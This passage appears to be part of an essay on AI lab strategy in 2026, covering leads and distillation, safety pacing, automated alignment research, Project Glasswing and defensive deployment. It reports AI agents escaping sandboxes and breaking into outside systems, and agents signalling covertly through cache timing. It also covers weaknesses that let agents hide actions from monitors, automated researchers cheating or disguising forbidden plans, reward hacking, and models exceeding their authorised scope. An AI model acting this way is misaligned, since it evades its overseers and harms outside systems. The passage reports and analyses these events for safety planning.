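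Even if nobody distils a released model, competitors learn from it what is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and kept their full reasoning hidden. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, the following January, 130 days later by Raschka's count. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but after September every developer knew that the approach worked and was worth the expense. No security measure can keep that knowledge secret once customers have used the product. A developer can delay the disclosure only by delaying the release, which also delays any defensive use.

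### Selective information sharing

If a developer responded by publishing nothing, competitors would know less about the dangers of their own systems and have fewer ways to reduce them. Karnofsky instead proposed selective information sharing, as when Magma shares safety methods widely in phase 1 but keeps its weights private. He urged companies to start practising early with an internal process for these decisions and expected the first attempts to be clumsy.

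Safety knowledge is difficult to separate from capability knowledge because the two overlap. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also turned language models into much better products. Publishing the technique helped every competitor build something people would pay for, though keeping it secret would have held back a safety technique.

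Outside researchers can read a model's visible reasoning for signs of deception or a plan to misbehave, but competitors can use the same text to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Hiding the reasoning from everyone protects the developer's lead but prevents outsiders from checking it. A developer could instead show the full reasoning to approved evaluators and a summary to ordinary users, but then the public would have to trust the company's choice of evaluators.

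Warning others about a new AI capability can also help competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI was helping defenders find bugs, although it doesn't prove that Mythos caused the increase. But the announcement also showed every competitor a capability to aim for. Anthropic could have told only software maintainers, but a warning that reaches enough of them to be useful will probably reach competitors as well.

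When deciding what to share, a developer has to compare the lead time it would lose with the danger it would remove. Sharing a technique that shortens its lead by a month may still be worthwhile if the technique makes the next three developers' systems much safer. Details that mainly help others train stronger models are not worth sharing, even if they have some safety use.

### When AI speeds up AI research

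AI that helps build better AI could lengthen a lead, because the leader can use its strongest system before anyone else has an equal one. Suppose a follower is three months behind, and AI then doubles the leader's research speed for six months while the follower's speed stays the same. The leader does twelve months of ordinary work and the follower does six, so the gap grows from three months of ordinary work to nine. Competitors can't distil the system if the leader keeps it internal.

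But the follower's research will speed up too once it has comparable tools. If it reaches three times the ordinary speed, it can do those nine months of work in three. The leader's lead in research would then be three times what it was at the start, but its lead in time would still be only three months. If the follower's tools improved further, the lead in time would shrink even as the gap in capability remained large.

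Three months might still be enough if safety research also sped up, since at triple speed the leader could do nine months of safety work in that time. Negotiations with competitors, government decisions, and experiments that need scarce computing power would probably not speed up as much. Computing power could become the main limit on both capability and safety research. The company with the most chips would then gain the most from automation, whether or not it was the most careful.

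Developers report that their models are improving rapidly at professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of multi-step assignments, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also said that many of its employees turn first to the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for technical work. Neither claim shows how much OpenAI's research has sped up.

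Epoch's results support a more sceptical view. In October, Epoch reported testing six models on 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new employee would have. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Hong later tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work, and neither met Epoch's standard for employees. The ECI has also risen in a straight line since late 2024. If AI were already speeding up research dramatically, one might expect the line to bend upward. However, AI may be compensating for research that is getting harder, and an index of released models would miss a recent acceleration inside a company.

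In the same October tests, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Followers that depend on these models will therefore get less help with research for now, which favours the leader. That advantage would disappear if someone stole the leader's weights, because the thief would gain an automated researcher along with the model.

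## Slowing down while ahead

A lead improves safety only if the developer holds back its capability work, moves people and computing power to safety research, and returns to full speed before a competitor catches up. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes what this achieves by comparing the developer's capability frontier, the level of AI capability it has reached, with its safety range, which extends up to the highest level it can handle without a catastrophe. Development stays safe while the frontier is inside the range.

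Suppose one unit of capability is what developers ordinarily gain in a month, and a developer's newest model is two units below its safety limit. Capability rises by one unit a month and the limit by half a unit, so the model will cross the limit in four months. Suppose the developer instead moves enough staff and chips to safety that capability rises by only half a unit a month and the limit by three quarters. The margin now grows by a quarter of a unit each month, but a competitor six months behind, still at full speed, would catch up in a year. If the developer returns to full speed after eight months, it has a two-month lead and a margin of four units, enough for another eight months. It can safely gain 12 units of capability this way, compared with four if it had never slowed down. But it will have only a two-month lead the next time it needs to slow down. If it had started with a three-month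 lead, closer to those of 2026, the competitor would catch up after only six months of the slowdown.

Carlsmith names three ways to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress raises the limit, for instance through better control of a model's motives or tighter restrictions on what it can reach. Risk evaluation moves neither the frontier nor the limit, but the developer needs it to know where they are. In the example, the developer may have no margin on the first day if its estimate of the limit could be two units too high. Carlsmith's companion essay, *AI for AI safety*, defines capability restraint as the ability to slow or steer development when safety requires it, so a company that wants to stop but cannot afford to doesn't have it. He later wrote a separate essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in which he notes that he works at Anthropic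 but speaks only for himself.

Restraint, safety research, evaluation and information sharing are each weak without the others. Restraint achieves little without safety research, and a developer with excellent research but poor evaluation won't know when to stop. Since every developer has its own frontier and range, one company's restraint does nothing for the others' safety unless it shares what it learns.

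### When to spend the lead

A developer gains more calendar time by slowing down early, while AI helps only modestly with research. Suppose a competitor is three months of ordinary research behind. The competitor needs three months to catch up if the developer stops now, but only one if the developer waits until AI has tripled everyone's research speed. Stopping now therefore leaves three times as long for negotiations and other work that AI hardly speeds up. A developer that waits also risks losing its lead to theft or departing employees before it slows down.

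A late slowdown gives researchers stronger systems to study and to use as helpers, which is why Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once a powerful system exists. Some failures may not appear in weaker models, and a fix that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues for using frontier AI labour for safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. If AI triples the speed of safety research, one late month yields as much as three early ones, and researchers spend it on more relevant systems. But the developer has to rely on systems it does not yet trust.

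A sensible compromise is to do the slow work early and save most of the lead for the point when AI can carry out much of the alignment research but could not yet cause a catastrophe if it misbehaved. There may be no such point, or the developer may not recognise it. The success of this plan depends heavily on how early AI becomes useful for this research.

### Automated alignment research

In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that AI is already useful for some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

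Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any outcome. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single AI chip. A separate evaluator tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated, for each one, how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

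(trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also barred the agents from training on benchmark questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

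Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods AI agents found for ten alignment failures closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety were also given up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favoured the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck.

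One smaller test is closer to Magma's situation, because the researcher was weaker than the system it worked on. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet was optimising the same audit of ten failures that produced the score, so its result is only weak evidence of overall alignment.

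A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined cheater could tamper with the scoring itself. They also did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. Their fast search depended on 30-minute experiments, and failures that appear only after days of independent work would take far longer to study.

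The agents also had benchmarks that showed whether a fix worked, which much alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that important parts of the research are too vague for people to check reliably. Even if no AI sabotages the work, systematic errors could get past both human and AI reviewers and leave a developer confident in a misaligned system. Unlike a developer that knows it has found no solution, this developer would underestimate its own action risk and deploy too early. The Anthropic study can't settle this objection, since Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that are easy to measure.

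### The pauses of 2026

Companies now use the word "pacing" to mean advancing capability no faster than safety work can keep up. In the spring of 2026, before its models had caused any public incident, Anthropic did some of this in reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks in simulated environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing environments faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%.

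Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off capability work, and stopped developing most new product features. Teams could return only after meeting set criteria, which most had done by early summer. This is the clearest recent case of a company moving resources as Carlsmith's model requires. But some human reviewers dismissed real flaws in environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use.

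To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave as much. The experiment suggests that the April work made the company's models safer, though the effect is probably smaller in normal training, where flawed environments are a minority.

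OpenAI's first pause followed an attack in July, when agents taking a test of hacking skill escaped from their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over such a risk.

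OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for a two-week pause in RL training of the latest models the company intended to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments stayed on hold longer.

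OpenAI used the time to isolate its systems better and monitor more of them, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. When OpenAI replayed the July attack, the new monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Astra also behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated hacking tests without the usual safeguards, Sol went after off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, so the pause contributed little to it.

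OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, and an outside environment had mistakenly given them internet access. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and paused higher-risk, but not lower-risk, RL environments for several weeks.

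Anthropic had resumed most of its RL by 31 August, with a new program monitoring the riskier environments for escape attempts. It later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added direct tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error during training to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October. The company kept some agents trying to break out of its sandboxes, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access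 for frontier model training* reports that the agents also found a way to signal to one another by timing how long data took to load from a processor's cache.

OpenAI fixed these flaws and now trains frontier models offline, using a store of saved web pages. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. On 22 October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

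The company also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI continued to develop other models and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, the decision delayed OpenAI by two to seven weeks, depending on the planned October date. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards. It also said that the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage.

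These were real sacrifices in a year when a top model typically kept first place for only about seven weeks. Still, the training pauses were far shorter than the six months or more that Karnofsky gave Magma. Both companies also slowed down in the same summer, which limited what either lost to the other. Apart from Anthropic's work in the spring, they acted only after a model had escaped or failed a test. In Carlsmith's terms, risk evaluation was the weak point, because the developers learned from accidents that their frontier had left the safety range.

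### The case against racing

A developer could try to avoid such sacrifices by racing for a bigger lead first and doing the safety work later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that this defeats its own purpose. They write mainly about states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon and would give its owner a decisive advantage. On the usual view, racing is then each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner, partly because it makes safety research less likely to succeed.

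Suppose the developer in the example at the start of this section instead moves staff from safety to capability, so that capability rises by 1.5 units a month and the safety limit by only 0.25 units. It will cross the limit in about seven weeks instead of four months, and will have added less than a month to its lead. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in the spring, when new training environments arrived faster than anyone could vet them.

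Supporters of racing answer that a developer without frontier systems cannot study them or use them to do research, so slowing AI development would slow alignment research too. *The Checklist*, a plan written from Anthropic's point of view, argues that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, so running short of computing power or missing an important new method would also set back that work.

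The evidence from 2026 partly supports this reply. The July escape involved models capable enough to get out of a sealed sandbox, and experiments on much weaker ones might not have revealed the danger. But Chen and colleagues developed their methods on small models that anyone can download, and the methods still worked on larger ones, so some alignment research clearly doesn't need a frontier model as its subject.

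The reply is also an argument for having frontier systems, and a developer can have them without racing. Once it has such a system, slowing down gives its researchers more time to study it before the next one arrives. Speed helps safety only if the developer would otherwise lose access to frontier systems, and if it stops to do the research once it has them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they doubt that such certainty is realistic. They also point out that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow.

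## Defensive deployment and the hardening of society

Besides slowing down to make its own system safer, a developer can use its lead to protect everyone else through defensive deployment. It gives a safe system to the people who run important software, laboratories and public services while no attacker has an equal one. They can then fix many of the weaknesses that a dangerous system would exploit before one appears.

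The head start has to be long enough for defenders to find a weakness, design a fix and get it installed. The developer also has to be right that its system is safe, because defenders will give the system their source code and access to their networks. A misaligned system could report nine flaws and hide a tenth to exploit later.

Karnofsky's main channels for defensive deployment have different requirements:

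| Channel | What safe systems do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Find and patch holes that a dangerous system could exploit | A head start, and people who can install the fixes |
| Threat assessment | Demonstrate how AI could do serious harm | Decision-makers who will change their plans on such evidence |
| Monitoring | Look for signs of dangerous AI projects | Legal authority or consent, and limits on what the system passes on |
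| Competition for money and allies | Do work that a misaligned system could otherwise live off | Wide adoption, and systems as capable as the misaligned ones |

Ordinary sales already create some competition for money, but an escaped system could still steal or commit fraud, so this channel also depends on good security. The overlap with commerce also makes the argument easy to abuse, since a company can call almost any product launch defensive. The best evidence so far comes from security, where Anthropic and OpenAI tried defensive deployment in 2026.

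### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It decided against a general release and gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

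Some of the flaws had survived decades of scrutiny. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have fixed both.

In an update on 22 May under the same title, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

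Anthropic expected the advantage to be temporary. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of which supply software or essential services to others.

### Why fixing takes longer than finding

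Mozilla could fix its own browser, but much of the world's software relies on open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic searches these projects for vulnerabilities itself. Its models first produce candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities before any triage. Then one of six outside security firms usually tries to reproduce the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report. The maintainer has to write and release a patch, and users have to install it.

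Maintainers have patched vulnerabilities much more slowly than Anthropic has reported them. As of 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 known patches. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports had tripled to 4,458. Over that period, Anthropic sent about 149 new reports a week, and maintainers released about 23 patches a week. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if no more reports arrived. At least 28,000 other candidate vulnerabilities had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer.

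Patching and disclosing a single serious flaw takes about two months, well within a six-month head start. Anthropic said in May that such a flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By industry custom, the finder then waits about another 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. Maintainers have more trouble when thousands of reports arrive together, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

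Open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months on cyber tasks. That lag, counted from 7 April, would end in October or early November, when maintainers had patched about one in eight reported flaws. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview could take longer to appear than the usual lag suggests. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix is released, and many users may not have installed it.

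The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced, and 3,225 of its reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they pose little risk.

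Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The ledger listed 202 fixed findings, although Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its dashboard at the time. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the ledger.

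In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without details. Anthropic withholds the details because publishing them before a fix exists would help attackers. It posts a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm that the record hasn't changed. Withholding the details is reasonable, but the public still can't judge most of the findings during the months when the head start matters.

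AI can both find flaws and write patches for them. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had been used to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. That is about 30 times the weekly rate for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

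If that explanation is right, better models alone won't clear the queue. Someone who knows the project still has to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else, and volunteers won't have more time for this when models improve. Far more of Anthropic's initial funding went to running the model than to the people who maintain the code. The company has since supported an effort to help maintainers process bug reports.

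Attackers do not yet seem to have taken much advantage of the gap. In an August interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed figures showing that recorded vulnerabilities rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number exploited did not grow year over year. Perhaps attackers already had more usable flaws than they needed. They may also have lacked models as capable as the defenders', in which case the figures are a poor guide to what will happen once they get such models.

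### Who gets access

OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical on 1 September because the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that took control of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, then escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

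Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but restrict its most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get access to those abilities first, followed by approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI would not name the organisations.

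For ordinary users, OpenAI relied partly on training Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work. A security team testing its own network may ask for much the same help as an intruder.

Many defenders had found that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer sensitive requests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the model can find previously unknown flaws and combine several into one attack.

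Approving more defenders also gives attackers more ways to get in. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000. A leaked account is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can notice the misuse and shut the account down, but an attacker may need only a few hours with the model.

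Keeping the group small leaves most defenders without access. Glasswing's launch partners were large American technology organisations and one bank. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the first group had too few organisations from power, water, healthcare and communications. An expansion that month brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. In October it opened a larger verification programme with three levels of access.

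Small operators need help as well as access, because a water utility with one IT employee can do little with a list of 400 flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for water systems, electricity grids, local governments, small banks and similar organisations. OpenAI wants them to use the subsidised access within six months, starting in the United States. Much of this help consists of OpenAI's own products, so it may cost the company considerably less than $1 billion. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so the company also has a commercial interest in the work.

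### Hardening beyond software

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to plan hardening in any field. It traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Much of AI safety policy acts on the first two stages, for example by training models to refuse requests. Societal adaptation means reducing the damage a capability does once it has spread.

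Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on development and spread to become less effective as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. They group adaptation measures by where they act in the chain. For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, the measures could include:

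- Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, through early detection of intruders and international agreements to prosecute them.
- Defence stops an attempted attack from succeeding, for instance by patching the grid's software.
- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

The effects of these measures multiply. If hardening halves the number of attacks, the share that succeed, and the damage from each successful attack, expected damage falls to one eighth of its original level, even though each measure is only moderately effective. The benefit is smaller when an attacker can defeat several measures through one weakness, as when an intruder in the grid's network can also disable the backups.

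The same approach applies to a pandemic that someone starts deliberately with help from AI. One avoidance measure is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening costs far less than protecting a whole population, but an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. It also works less well against harmful sequences that differ from the known ones.

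Air disinfection can protect people from an airborne germ that nobody has seen before. Filters remove it from the air, and certain ultraviolet lamps inactivate it. In a standard model of indoor infection, known as the Wells-Riley equation, a person's chance of infection is

1 − exp(−D/Q),

where Q is the supply of clean air, and D depends on how much infectious material people breathe out and how long others stay in the room. If someone starts with a 30% risk, doubling the clean air reduces it to about 16%.

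Cleaner air also makes it easier for other measures to stop an outbreak. Suppose that each infected person infects three others, and cleaner air cuts that to 1.5. Masks and staying at home then have to prevent only a third of the remaining infections to stop the outbreak from growing, instead of two thirds. But someone has to install and maintain the equipment in each building, so protecting a whole country would probably take years.

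Stockpiles of masks, medicines and food can help people get by until a vaccine is available. In the Covid-19 pandemic, almost 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the authorisation of the first vaccine to complete large trials. Vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Stockpiles also need upkeep. The United States used much of its reserve of N95 masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when Covid-19 arrived.

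Resilient infrastructure can be slow to build as well. Manufacturers make large power transformers to order, and utilities often wait two years or more for one. A developer with a three-month lead can help people patch software in that time, but it cannot renovate a country's buildings or replace its grid. Most physical hardening has to begin well before a dangerous system exists. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine or a better filter more than it speeds up manufacturing and installation.

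That early investment is hard to secure because its benefits are so widely shared. Someone who pays for clean air in an office also protects the workers' families and everyone they meet. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) applies this point to AI companies, which have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how vulnerable a society is and how well it can cope and adapt, which could help governments decide where to spend first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested, so governments still have little evidence to guide them.

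Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, and implementing it while measuring whether it works. They acknowledge that this can be slow, as when societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. They recommend releasing AI systems in stages so that institutions can go through the cycle before a capability becomes widespread.

### Defensive acceleration

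In *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues for making such work a general priority. He calls his approach decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include open-source vaccines, devices that detect viruses in indoor air, and wastewater monitoring that catches outbreaks early. 80,000 Hours reports that his earlier essay on the idea inspired Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, to start a defensive technology programme.

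Buterin rejects slowing all technology as an alternative, because it would sacrifice large benefits and favour whoever secretly kept going. He also rejects giving a central authority control over defence, because everyone would be exposed if that authority made mistakes or became the threat. He warns that in a world where attacking is easy, someone may offer protection and use the position to take power permanently.

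By this standard Project Glasswing is defensive but not decentralised, because one company decides who can use its model for defence. If Anthropic published the weights, it would distribute power more widely but also give attackers immediate access to the model. Buterin's approach is easier to apply to an air filter, which is of little use to an attacker, than to a model that can both repair a system and break into it.

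The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that defensive technology might be enough if society had 50 years to build it, but that AGI could be three years away, and AI far beyond human ability could follow three years after that. Buterin accepts that defence might then need help from measures that slow dangerous AI. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and takes over. This would give a utility, for example, a financial reason to install security patches sooner.

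If liability were not enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. He offers no measurements to support that ratio, and it seems optimistic for tasks such as replacing electrical transformers. It is more plausible for software, where existing engineers could set aside other work and start on the backlog immediately.

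### The balance of offence and defence

Defensive deployment assumes that defenders can get more protection out of a safe system than attackers can undo with a comparable one. Whether they can depends partly on how much both sides invest. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to show that when both sides invest more, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders once investment is high enough.

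A small example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share x of them independently. Defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find. The expected number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

100 × x × (1 − f × x).

| Share each side finds | Open flaws if defenders fix all they find | Open flaws if they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
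| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 100% | 0 | 88 |

If defenders fix everything they find, better tools make the program more dangerous until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. If defenders fix only 12%, the patched share of Anthropic's open-source reports in November, better tools only make it more dangerous. The danger peaks at x = 1/(2f), where x is the share of flaws each side finds and f is the share of found flaws that defenders fix, so it can start to fall only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. For software, how quickly defenders fix flaws may determine which side benefits from better AI.

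The example leaves out the defenders' head start. If attackers later use similar models, they will probably find many of the flaws that defenders found first, which makes early repairs more valuable. Researchers do sometimes find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The example also leaves out factors that favour attackers. New code brings new flaws, and a published patch can show attackers how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Defenders also have to close nearly all the flaws, because an attacker may need only one.

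Defenders have fewer advantages in biology than in software. In software, attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, and a developer can copy a patch to millions of machines with almost no extra work. Learning that people are vulnerable to a new virus doesn't provide a cure, and publishing the discovery may help someone make the virus. The virus copies itself as it spreads, while defenders have to manufacture each vaccine dose and give it to a person. But the attacker still needs materials, laboratory skill and time, so screening and access controls matter more than they do for software.

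A developer with a head start in biology should therefore be careful about searching for new dangers and publishing them the way a security company publishes software flaws once patches exist. Clean air, protective equipment and early detection are safer ways to use the head start because they work without anyone describing the next pathogen in advance. Investment can also shift the balance between attack and defense in biology. A few air filters make little difference to an epidemic, but with enough protection each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak dies out.

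### Defending against a stronger system

Even good defences may fail against a misaligned system much more capable than the safe ones. It could use flaws that no defender's model can recognise, release several pathogens at once, or persuade employees to give it access. Fixing every flaw that Mythos Preview can find would provide little protection from a system that finds different ones. Some writers conclude that gradual measures of this kind can never be enough.

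Even a much more capable system would have to obtain computers, electricity and, for many purposes, people willing to work for it. Hospitals could keep running on backup generators that the system cannot reach through a network, and air filters would still remove particles carrying a virus that the system had designed. Such measures make a takeover slower and more likely to be noticed, even if they cannot prevent one.

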